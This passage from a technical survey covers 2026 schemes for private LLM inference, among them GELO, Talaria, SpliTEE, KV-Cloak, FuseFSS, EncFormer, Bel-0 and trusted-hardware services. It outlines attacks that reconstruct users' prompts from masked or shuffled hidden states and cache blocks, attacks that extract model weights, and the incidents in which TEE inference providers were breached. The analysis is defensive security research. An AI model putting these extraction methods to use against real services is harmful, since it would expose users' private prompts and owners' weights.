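The server sees the public weights and the blended rows. Infinitely many combinations of A and H produce the same U, so U alone does not determine the hidden states. But real hidden states follow patterns. Among 3.5 million distinct hidden states from Llama-2-7B, nearly all had about the same length, and most of their variation lay in roughly 123 of 4,096 directions. An attacker can look for a way to undo the blending that gives rows with these patterns.

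A rotation is the kind of A that takes the least computation, but rotating the rows leaves the matrix HᵀH unchanged, so the server learns exactly how the columns of the hidden states vary together. GELO can avoid this by using an A that is not a rotation, which takes more computation and causes larger rounding errors. Alternatively, it can add about 5% random "shield" rows, up to ten times as long as the real ones, to distort the statistics.

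Strong shields greatly weakened attacks that used signal-separation methods, which engineers use to pull apart mixed recordings. With weak shields, in batches of 256 rows or more, the best 5% of the recovered rows had a similarity to real hidden states of 0.97 to 0.99 out of 1. With shields ten times as long as the real rows, that similarity stayed below 0.28. Knowing some of the batch's tokens in advance helped the attacker little until it knew more than 90% of them.

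Belikov and Fedotov also trained a transformer with 60 million parameters on blended batches, with less reassuring results. Its first task was to identify which texts had gone into a batch. Guessing would put 6% of the probability on the right texts. The transformer put 82% on them when the shields were weak, and between 23% and 50% when the shields were ten times as long as the real rows. One setting reduced this to 7%, but the same setting gave 54% when the attacker compared the batch with text representations from a Qwen model instead of Llama 2. A server that already has a copy of the lawyer's contract might therefore be able to tell that someone is processing it.

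Recovering individual hidden states is harder. The model stayed close to the guessing rate of about 6.5% when each batch mixed many texts, but reached 41% with four texts of 64 tokens each, even with shields five times as long as the real rows. Belikov and Fedotov conclude that the main protection comes from mixing many texts, since rows from one text share a context that the attacker can exploit. A long contract would fill much of a batch by itself, so it would get less of this protection than short questions do.

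They describe their argument as "Not a cryptographic proof". In a benchmark on random data, the masking itself added 20% to 30% to the computing time at most batch sizes. In a prototype that ran a 7-billion-parameter model across several graphics cards, speed fell from 3,679 to 669 tokens per second, mostly because of moving data.

### Talaria: a mask built from a public base

Talaria has to protect the model's weights as well as the client's prompt, because the cloud company owns the weights and does not want the client to learn them. Huang, Zhao and colleagues presented Talaria in *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* at the ACL conference in July 2026. The client sends its prompt to a confidential virtual machine, a trusted environment that the cloud company provides and the client checks before sending anything. The weights stay on the company's ordinary graphics processors.

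The virtual machine adds a random mask and must later subtract the mask's product with the weights. It does not have the weights, and it cannot show the company the mask. Huang and colleagues solve this with a public base:

1. During setup, the virtual machine sends the company a public matrix, and the company returns its product with the weights. In the earlier example, the base could be the single row (1, 4, −2), with the product (13, 13).
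2. For each new token, the virtual machine draws fresh private multipliers, say 5. The mask is then (5, 20, −10), and its product with the weights must be 5 × (13, 13) = (65, 65).
3. The company receives the masked state (7, 20, −9) and returns (71, 70).
4. The virtual machine subtracts (65, 65) and gets the true result, (6, 5).

The company sees its own weights, the masked hidden states, and public facts such as the prompt's length. The real base has m rows, where m is smaller than the hidden-state length d, so infinitely many weight matrices are consistent with what the virtual machine receives. The answer is identical, token for token, to the one produced without protection.

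Huang and colleagues used three published reconstruction methods, including the classifier that Luo, Yu and Xiao had built against Petals. They trained the classifier on 80% of each of four text collections and tested it on the rest. On average, it recovered 97.56% of prompt tokens from unprotected states and 1.34% from masked ones. For answer tokens, the figures were 97.51% and 1.25%. A competing defense that replaces words in the prompt before sending it let the attacker recover about 85% of the tokens. Results were similar for models from 0.6 to 70 billion parameters.

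The paper's theorem limits how well anyone can tell two hidden states apart, but its assumptions do not match the deployed mask. Under the theorem, if the states differ by 100 in total and the mask ranges over a million, the chance of a correct guess rises from 50% to at most 50.005%. This bound assumes random numbers that cover every direction, but Talaria's masks are always combinations of the m public rows, which leaves d − m directions uncovered. In the small example, every mask is a multiple of (1, 4, −2), so masking does not change four times the first number minus the second, which is 8 both before (4 × 2 − 0) and after (4 × 7 − 20).

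Huang and colleagues acknowledge this in an appendix and explain that a larger m hides more of the prompt, but if m reached d, the virtual machine's data would determine the company's weights. They tested the classifier on the uncovered part. With m at half of d, their default, it recovered 1.24% of the tokens from one collection. With m at 1% of d, it recovered 6.35%. The second figure is surprisingly low, because a mask that covers only 1% of the directions leaves nearly all of the hidden state exposed, and the classifier recovered 97% of the tokens from fully exposed states. The classifier may have been poorly suited to the projected data, in which case the low scores are a poor measure of the information that remains.

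The base products also take up memory. For an 8-billion-parameter model, each virtual machine needed 8.3 gigabytes, about half as much as a private copy of the whole model.

### SpliTEE: noise that the user's side removes

*SpliTEE* (Batan Arachchige, Carpentier and colleagues, September 2026) adds noise in the manner of differential privacy. A virtual machine protected by Intel's TDX technology handles the prompt, the nonlinear steps and the mask, while an ordinary graphics processor multiplies the noisy values by the weights. SpliTEE subtracts the effect of the noise from each result before inference continues. In the earlier experiments by Dong, Meng and colleagues, the noise stayed in the calculation and ruined the model at levels too low to stop the attack.

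Its predecessor Slalom, which Florian Tramèr and Dan Boneh published in 2019 for other neural networks, hides values under random numbers in a finite number system, much like secret sharing. Slalom has to round the model's weights and values to fit that system, which reduces accuracy. SpliTEE keeps ordinary decimal numbers, which limits how large the noise can be. A computer that keeps eight digits and adds 1,000,000 to 0.12345678 stores 1,000,000.1, so subtracting the 1,000,000 leaves only 0.1.

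Batan Arachchige and colleagues therefore calculated how much each outsourced input can vary, which determines how much noise a given level of privacy requires. They then derived a limit on the rounding error and chose a privacy level at which the error does not change the model's answers.

The SpliTEE paper tested an attacker that trains its own language model to reconstruct prompts from what the graphics processor sees. Without noise, the attacker recovered almost 80% of the text. With noise, even after training on noisy examples, it did no better than guessing an unrelated prompt, which matches only on words the two prompts happen to share. The tests used models of 3 and 4 billion parameters. SpliTEE ran nearly twice as fast as the same model entirely inside TDX, and up to 43% faster than Slalom adapted to language models.

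### Recovering the owner's weights from shuffled values

Two attacks published in 2026 target shuffling, alone or combined with masks. The May attack threatens the model owner's secret but reveals nothing about the user's prompt. In PermLLM and similar designs, the shuffle is supposed to keep the weights private from the user. The attack by Thomas and colleagues did not test that protection.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the shuffling defense in *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference* and found that a user can recover the weights. (They are a different team from the Li and colleagues behind MPCFormer.) The attack again works because a shuffle leaves the values unchanged. When two hidden states are nearly equal, each number in one has a close match in the other, even if the two were shuffled differently. A user can therefore put differently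 shuffled values into a common order without learning the original one, and with enough of them can calculate the weights.

The attacker follows the protocol but chooses its own prompts. On Pythia-70m and GPT-2, Li and colleagues used queries costing about one dollar to recover weights that differed from the real ones by between 0.0001 and 0.01 on their measure. The recovered rows and columns are in a different order, but the weights perform the same calculation. Both models are small by current standards, with 70 million and 124 million parameters.

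As in the prompt case, the designers relied on the number of possible orders, but the attacker doesn't need to guess the order. The finding matters to a company that has fine-tuned a model on private data and hoped shuffling would keep the new weights secret. It doesn't affect an open-weight model such as the lawyer's, since anyone can download the weights.

### KV-Cloak and its reused secrets

Serving systems often move their cache of earlier tokens' attention keys and values to other machines or share it between requests. KV-Cloak masks and shuffles this cache to stop anyone with access to the storage from reading it. It splits the cache into blocks, typically of 16 tokens, multiplies each block by secret matrices, adds a marker to one row so that the legitimate system can reverse the process, and shuffles the rows.

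KV-Cloak picks a new shuffle for each block but reuses the same matrices and marker across many requests. Its design relied on the number of possible row orders, which is 16!, or about 21 trillion, for a block of 16 rows.

*When Shuffling Fails*, from November 2026, reports that this count can be misleading. If a block contains only one repeated token, its rows are identical, so shuffling changes only the position of the marker. The block then has 16 distinct outcomes instead of 21 trillion. With so few outcomes, an attacker could learn the reused secrets from its own text and apply what it learned to other people's text.

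*When Shuffling Fails* tested 3,000 real user prompts on eleven open-weight models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Its attack recovered every token in every complete block, over 116 million matches without an error, but not their order within a block. When a language model guessed the order, it put 29% of the tokens in the right place and got one prompt in 602 exactly right. Hiding the order still does little to protect private details. In a test with made-up requests, an attacker that knew the surrounding text and had a list of 100 candidate values, such as passwords or card numbers, picked the right one 97.5% of the time.

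The attack has demanding conditions. The attacker needs:

- the original weights of the model, which must be public;
- the ability to submit its own text and read the protected cache that results;
- access to the victim's stored cache blocks from the model's first layer;
- a victim whose request used the same secrets as the attacker's.

An operator of the storage could meet all of these conditions, but the researchers did not measure how often real systems let two users share secrets. The last condition is essential. Recovery fell from 100% to 0.4% when they replaced the secrets but kept the old estimates.

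They also sent repeated tokens through PermLLM and found the same reduction. After they sorted the numbers within each row, the number of possible arrangements fell to the number of rows. They did not recover any tokens from PermLLM and note that each design would need its own method for finding the secrets. PermLLM reveals the shuffled values only to the user, so the result does not show that the provider could read the prompt.

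KV-Cloak's developers confirmed the vulnerability on 17 November 2026. To fix it, the researchers propose VeilKV, which replaces masks and shuffles with standard authenticated encryption. Each key is limited to one owner, one request and one period of time, and a trusted component decrypts the cache before the model uses it. The model's output stayed identical, and VeilKV rejected all 493,640 attempts to alter or misuse stored data. VeilKV takes 103 to 555 milliseconds to protect a cache, compared with about 32 for KV-Cloak. It protects the cache only in storage, because computation can't be done on the encrypted bytes.

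### How long each secret lasts

The four designs from earlier in this section also depend on fresh secrets, to different degrees.

| Design | Who holds the mask | What the untrusted server sees | What stays secret, and for how long | Attacks the designers tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AloePri | Client | Substitute tokens, transformed weights and hidden states | Vocabulary and key matrices, until the client transforms the model again | Seven, on weights, hidden states and word frequencies |
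| GELO | Trusted graphics processor | Blended rows from most layers | Blending matrix, for one batch | Signal separation, known tokens, two tasks for a trained transformer |
| Talaria | Confidential virtual machine | Masked hidden states | Multipliers, for one token; the base is public and fixed | Three reconstruction attacks |
| SpliTEE | Virtual machine under Intel TDX | Noisy inputs to matrix products | The noise added to those inputs | A language model trained to reconstruct prompts |

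All the tests come from the designers, who used different attacks, models and measures of success, so the results cannot be used to rank the designs. Neither GELO nor Talaria reports a test of vocabulary matching. General attacks are a weak test of a new scheme. A method that their designers had not considered broke STIP and Centaur, and the attack on KV-Cloak exploits a marker that only KV-Cloak has. *When Shuffling Fails* warns that repairing a scheme to stop one attack does not by itself show that the scheme is secure.

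There is some evidence that GELO's fresh secrets work. Belikov and Fedotov tested whether a server gains by storing many batches, and a separation method designed for several recordings did no better on ten batches than on one. The environment also checks for large numbers of repeated tokens and inserts random ones to break the pattern.

Reuse exposes AloePri the most, because it replaces "contract" with the same substitute in every prompt. The server sees a substitution cipher in which common words remain common. Lin and colleagues tested an attack that matches word frequencies on Chinese medical questions. When the attacker had general text for comparison, its 100 best guesses included the right token 1% of the time. This rose to 3.8% with other medical text and 16.5% with text from the same collection. Even then, a 2021 deciphering model produced nothing readable. Lin and colleagues conclude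 that the protection holds, but the attack works better when the attacker knows more about the client's field, and contracts resemble one another more than most documents do. The lawyer could limit the exposure by changing the substitutes regularly, but for a model of DeepSeek's size, each change would take another eight hours of processing and a new upload of all the weights.

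## Provable privacy in 2026 and what it costs

Schemes that relied on shuffling or reused masks were vulnerable to attacks their designers had not considered. Secret sharing and homomorphic encryption prevent such attacks as long as their assumptions hold, because no single party ever has a readable hidden state. These methods have been slow and hard to apply to large models. PUMA needed 200 seconds to process eight tokens, and the largest model Das and colleagues found under conventional cryptographic protection had 13 billion parameters. In 2026, several teams made such protocols faster, and some moved to much larger models by hiding only the prompt and leaving the weights public.

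### Two servers that may cheat

*Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference* (Gupta, Katz and Miers, 2026) describes a protocol that lets someone with a small device, such as a phone, have two servers run an open-weight model. As long as the servers do not collude, neither learns anything about the user's queries, even if it departs from the protocol.

Public weights make private inference easier because each server can multiply its own share by them without sending any messages, as in Marill. Suppose the secret is 11, split into shares 6 and 5 modulo 16, and the public weight is 3. The first server computes 6 × 3 = 18, which is 2 modulo 16, and the second computes 5 × 3 = 15. Their results add up to 17, which is 1 modulo 16. The true product, 11 × 3 = 33, is also 1 modulo 16.

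The protocol runs about 11 to 14 times as fast as Sigma. Each server does no more work than ordinary inference requires, so the remaining delay must come from the user's device and the network. For Llama 2-70B, the device stores 179 megabytes, compared with the 140 gigabytes it would need to run the model alone.

If the same ratio applied to Sigma's 23-second pass through Llama2-7B, the new protocol would take about two seconds. This estimate is rough because the comparison depends on the connection and on whether Sigma's time includes delivering its keys, which the Sigma and PUMA teams disagreed about.

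The user can also check the result, using information that the model's owner publishes with the weights. Without such a check, a lawyer who pays for DeepSeek-R1 cannot easily tell whether the host ran a smaller and cheaper model. The check does not detect collusion, because two servers that pool their data could still return the correct answer.

*Maverick* (2026) needs only one server, so the user does not have to rely on a promise between two companies. The user's device masks the inputs to the linear operations, and the server multiplies the masked values by the public weights. Talaria and SpliTEE also mask the inputs to matrix products, but they keep the masks in trusted hardware at the cloud company, while Maverick keeps them with the user. The protection depends on the assumption that the masks are pseudorandom, meaning that no efficient test can tell them from truly random numbers.

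Maverick also lets the user verify the server's work and adds negligible overhead on the server. Tests covered open-weight models with up to 400 billion parameters, more than half the size of the lawyer's model. Because Maverick outsources only the linear operations, the user's device and the server must exchange data at every layer, so a slow connection would delay each token.

### A common recipe for the nonlinear steps

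*FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) improves on Sigma in a more conventional setting, where two servers hold shares of the user's prompt and both follow the protocol. As in Sigma, the servers see only a masked version of each secret and apply prepared keys to it.

Sigma has a separate hand-built protocol for each nonlinear function. Ma and colleagues consider this brittle because each protocol needs its own corrections for numbers that wrap around the ring. FuseFSS replaces these protocols with a compiler that turns a short description of a function into a protocol. The description lists the function's input intervals, a simple polynomial for each interval, and any yes-or-no facts the calculation needs. PUMA's four-piece version of GELU would be described this way.

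For every such function, the servers then do the same two things:

1. They evaluate all the necessary comparisons together, which gives each server a share of every yes or no.
2. They look up the polynomial for the interval that contains the secret value, which gives each server a share of its coefficients.

Neither server learns which interval it was. The servers finish with a fixed series of operations on their shares. Finding the largest score in a softmax row still requires standard MPC because it involves many values at once.

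FuseFSS ran 1.24 to 1.50 times as fast as Sigma on BERT and GPT-style models, with the same accuracy and 9% to 16% less traffic during inference. The dealer's keys were 20% to 24% smaller, a modest saving that would cut Sigma's 256 gigabytes of keys for GPT-2 with 1,024 tokens to about 200.

### Why each mask works only once

As with Beaver's triples, using a mask twice reveals the difference between the two secrets, because the mask cancels out when someone subtracts one masked number from the other. Suppose the secrets 11 and 3 both get the mask 9. The servers see 11 + 9 = 20, which is 4 in the ring of 16, and 3 + 9 = 12. Subtracting gives 4 − 12 = −8, which is 8 in this ring, the same as 11 − 3. A server that knows or guesses one of the secrets can then work out the other.

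The security proof for this kind of masking applies only if each mask is uniformly random and independent of all the others, so it doesn't cover software that reuses a mask. Such software would still give correct answers, so a user would have no sign that anything was wrong.

Ma and colleagues therefore draw a fresh mask for every number in the calculation and discard it after one run. One pass through Llama2-7B produces 45 million activation values, and each needs its own mask, which is one reason the keys are so large.

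The servers must not learn even part of a mask. Suppose they need to determine whether the first secret is below 8. They see only the masked value, 4, so they have to shift the threshold by the mask as well, and the correct answer depends on whether the mask plus 8 wraps around the ring. A server that learned that the sum wraps would know the mask is at least 8. Since the masked value is 4, the secret would have to be between 5 and 12, so this one bit would rule out half of the sixteen possible values.

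FuseFSS keeps that bit in shares. Its keys for a given function also have the same structure for every mask, because a key that was longer whenever the sum wrapped around would reveal the bit.

Privacy also depends on the dealer that prepares the keys. Ma and colleagues assume a "conceptual dealer" and leave its implementation open, but as in Sigma, whoever prepares the masks could unmask everything.

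### A client, a server and fewer conversions

*EncFormer* doesn't depend on a promise between companies, because one of its two parties is the user. Like the protocol of Liu and Liu, it uses ciphertexts for the matrix products and secret shares for the nonlinear steps. Its main contribution is to reduce the time and traffic needed to convert between the two.

One ciphertext holds a row of numbers in separate slots. The server can add or multiply all the slots at once, but rearranging them takes extra encrypted operations. A fast method for one matrix product is therefore of little use if the next step needs the numbers in a different arrangement. EncFormer restricts the calculation to three standard arrangements. When the arrangement still has to change, the server can often reorder its own weights in advance instead of rearranging the encrypted numbers. This takes little computation because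 the weights are not encrypted.

Each slot can also hold a complex number, which consists of two ordinary numbers. Earlier systems used only one of the two when converting a ciphertext into shares. EncFormer uses both, which halves the data at each conversion.

Averaged over the tests, EncFormer was 9.8 times as fast as BOLT, 2.1 times as fast as BumbleBee and 1.3 times as fast as BLB, all of which combine encryption with secret sharing. On BERT-base, it was 3.5 times as fast as THOR and 1.9 times as fast as Powerformer, which keep the data encrypted from start to finish.

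EncFormer's tests covered BERT-base, BERT-large and the smallest GPT-2, and accuracy on three language benchmarks stayed close to the original model's. BumbleBee took 13 minutes to produce one token on LLaMA-7B, a far larger model, so dividing that time by 2.1 would not give a reliable estimate for EncFormer.

### Parties that break the rules

FuseFSS and EncFormer assume that everyone follows the protocol. The earlier multiplication of 11 by 3 shows why this matters. If the second party sends 1 instead of 0 when the parties exchange masked values, both calculate with ε = 8 instead of 7, and the result is 4 instead of 1. The error, 3, is the other secret number. A cheating party who could see how the result had changed would learn that secret, and the honest party would notice nothing unusual.

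Protocols that protect against malicious parties require each party to prove that its messages are correct. In earlier such frameworks, the traffic for nonlinear steps grew with the square of the number of parties. For example, if every party sends one message to every other, three parties send 6 messages and ten send 90.

*SMASH* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes this grow only in proportion to the number of parties, partly by using a compact zero-knowledge proof that a party knows the right values. It ran up to 18.9 times as fast as existing frameworks, including MP-SPDZ and MD-ML, with up to 103 times less traffic.

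The number of message rounds during inference also stays constant, so long distances between the parties slow it down less. This matters for privacy too, because operators with a good reason not to collude are likely to be separate companies in separate places.

These are best-case figures, and the comparison is with other frameworks for the stricter setting. They do not show how much overhead protection against cheating adds compared with a protocol such as FuseFSS. Even with this protection, some party must stay honest, because the parties can pool their shares without sending any false messages.

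### Bel-0: a chatbot that runs on ciphertext

EncFormer's client has to take part in every nonlinear step. Fully homomorphic encryption lets the server do those steps too, so the client only encrypts the prompt and decrypts the answer. But each multiplication uses up some of a ciphertext's limited capacity for further calculation, and the server has to restore that capacity repeatedly through bootstrapping, which is computationally intensive.

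In August 2026, *Private LLM Inference with Homomorphic Encryption* (Lim, Agrawal and El Abbadi, 2026) described existing systems as still far from practical deployment. On 30 November, Belfort, a company that grew out of a cryptography laboratory in Leuven, released a public preview of Bel-0. According to *Bel-0 never sees your prompt. It still knows the answer* (De Poorter, 2026), Bel-0 runs all of Llama 3.1 8B on encrypted data, using eight Nvidia B200 graphics processors. It starts to answer within five seconds and then produces about two tokens per second. De Poorter, Belfort's chief executive, says this is more than 20 times the speed of the best academic prototypes.

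Belfort's *Current limitations* gives a more exact speed of 1.7 tokens per second, or about a minute for a 100-token answer. PUMA took 164 seconds to add a second token with LLaMA-7B, a model of similar size. At that rate, 100 tokens would take about four and a half hours. The user sends and receives only about 1.4 megabytes.

The preview also limits prompts to 128 tokens, and the prompt and answer together to 513, so the lawyer could submit a paragraph of the contract but not the whole contract. Bel-0 keeps no history between questions. It serves one person at a time, which makes each request expensive. Belfort estimates that sharing a processor among several users could yield about 2,800 tokens per dollar, and it plans to offer this in 2027.

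In the public preview, all users share one secret key, and Belfort has published the seed that generates it. Anyone who obtains a user's ciphertext can decrypt it, including Belfort and the cloud provider, so De Poorter's claim that "only the user holds the key to read the answer" does not hold for the preview. The encryption scheme may be sound, but its proof applies only if the key is secret.

Belfort states this and warns people to submit only test data. It used one key because the server needs about 45 gigabytes of evaluation keys for each secret key. With individual keys, each user would have to upload that much once. The shared key is a weakness of the demonstration, not the method, since testers have already run Bel-0 with their own keys. Belfort promises individual keys in future releases.

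Even with individual keys, the server would see the time, size and network address of each request. It could also run a different model and return the result as a valid ciphertext, because Bel-0 offers no proof of correct computation. Gupta, Katz and Miers close this gap with published checking information.

### The speeds side by side

The table includes Sigma because two of the 2026 systems report their speed relative to it.

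| System | Models | Test conditions | Reported speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigma (2024) | Llama2-7B | 128-token prompt; one A6000 graphics processor per party; 9.4 Gb/s, 0.05 ms delay | 23 s for one pass, without the keys |
| Gupta, Katz and Miers | Open-weight models, including Llama 2-70B | Small user device; two servers | 11 to 14 times as fast as Sigma |
| Ma and colleagues | BERT and GPT-style models | Two servers with graphics processors; keys prepared in advance | 1.24 to 1.50 times as fast as Sigma |
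| *EncFormer* | BERT-base, BERT-large, GPT2-base | Client and server; graphics processors | 1.3 to 9.8 times as fast as three earlier hybrid systems |
| Lv and colleagues | Framework for large language models | Several parties, some of which may cheat | Up to 18.9 times as fast as earlier frameworks |
| Bel-0 | Llama 3.1 8B | Prompts of up to 128 tokens; eight B200 graphics processors; one user at a time | First answer within 5 s, then 1.7 tokens per second |

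The rows do not form a ranking, because speed relative to Sigma depends on the model, the prompt and the network, and the two teams that report it protect different things from different adversaries. Bel-0 is the only 2026 system in the table with an absolute speed, and that speed comes from hardware that would cost far more than Sigma's two graphics cards.

### The commercial route: trusted hardware

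Most companies that sell private inference use trusted execution environments instead of cryptographic protocols. The model runs on plain values inside isolated hardware, so it avoids nearly all the overhead of the systems above. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, describes how the user can check such a service:

1. The provider publishes its source code, along with fingerprints of the finished programs.
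2. The hardware signs a certificate, called an attestation, that identifies the code it is running.
3. The user's software compares the certificate with the published fingerprints and, if they match, sends the encrypted prompt.
4. A program inside the protected machine decrypts the prompt and passes it to the model.

Phala, NEAR AI and Venice sell services of this kind, and OpenAI has begun to test one. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site Phoenix, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on 25 November that a small group of customers would try a feature called Private Inference. On its product page, OpenAI describes the feature as a combination of confidential computing and strict, verifiable controls that isolate customers' data while the model runs. The product is in alpha, and OpenAI has not announced a price.

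The pilot concerns the prompt during processing, whereas OpenAI's existing "Zero Data Retention" promise covers what happens afterward. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says that OpenAI does not keep eligible customers' prompts or answers after processing a request. But the prompt is readable on OpenAI's machines during processing, and customers have to take the company's word for what happens next. Attestation would give customers some evidence of their own.

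OpenAI pairs the new feature with automated safety checks that let its staff review risks without reading the content. In September, according to 凤凰网, Anthropic instead introduced a scheme that stores customers' data in their own cloud accounts under their own keys. That gives customers control over stored data, but does not by itself hide the prompt while the model processes it.

As with GELO, Talaria and SpliTEE, the user trusts a chip maker instead of a promise between two companies. The user relies on Intel, AMD or Nvidia to have built the isolation correctly and to protect the keys that sign certificates. The code inside the machine reads the whole prompt, so it must also be free of serious flaws. Somebody has to check the certificate and examine the code it identifies.

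Two incidents in November 2026 show how private inference on trusted hardware can fail even when the hardware works. The security researcher HD Moore planted fake secrets in prompts to AI providers and watched for anyone who used them. OpenRouter, a service that distributes requests among providers, then disconnected three companies, apparently including Phala. Miller reports that Phala's breached server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection, and that the attacker got in through a monitoring dashboard outside the trusted hardware. Proper use of the hardware should have stopped the breach. OpenRouter had been sending Phala 40 to 75 billion tokens a day, and after 11 November it sent none.

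Between 6 and 8 November, an attacker used a bug in NEAR AI's own software, inside the protected machine, to reach an administrative function that had no password, and ran malicious code. The certificate could not have prevented this because it identifies the running code but does not show that the code is safe.

An intruder inside a trusted environment can find the prompt itself, while an intruder at one of the two servers in a secret-sharing protocol finds only shares of it.

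Miller knows of no professional audit of this software except one in 2025, which covered a component that several providers share. The company teemoon had reviewed every NEAR AI release since July and reported the missing password in August, but it did not notice the two steps that made the attack possible.

Another reviewer found that Venice's server handled the key that encrypts the answer on its way back to the user. An insider could have substituted a different key and read the answers. Four volunteer reviews since March, including Miller's, had missed the problem in the same code.
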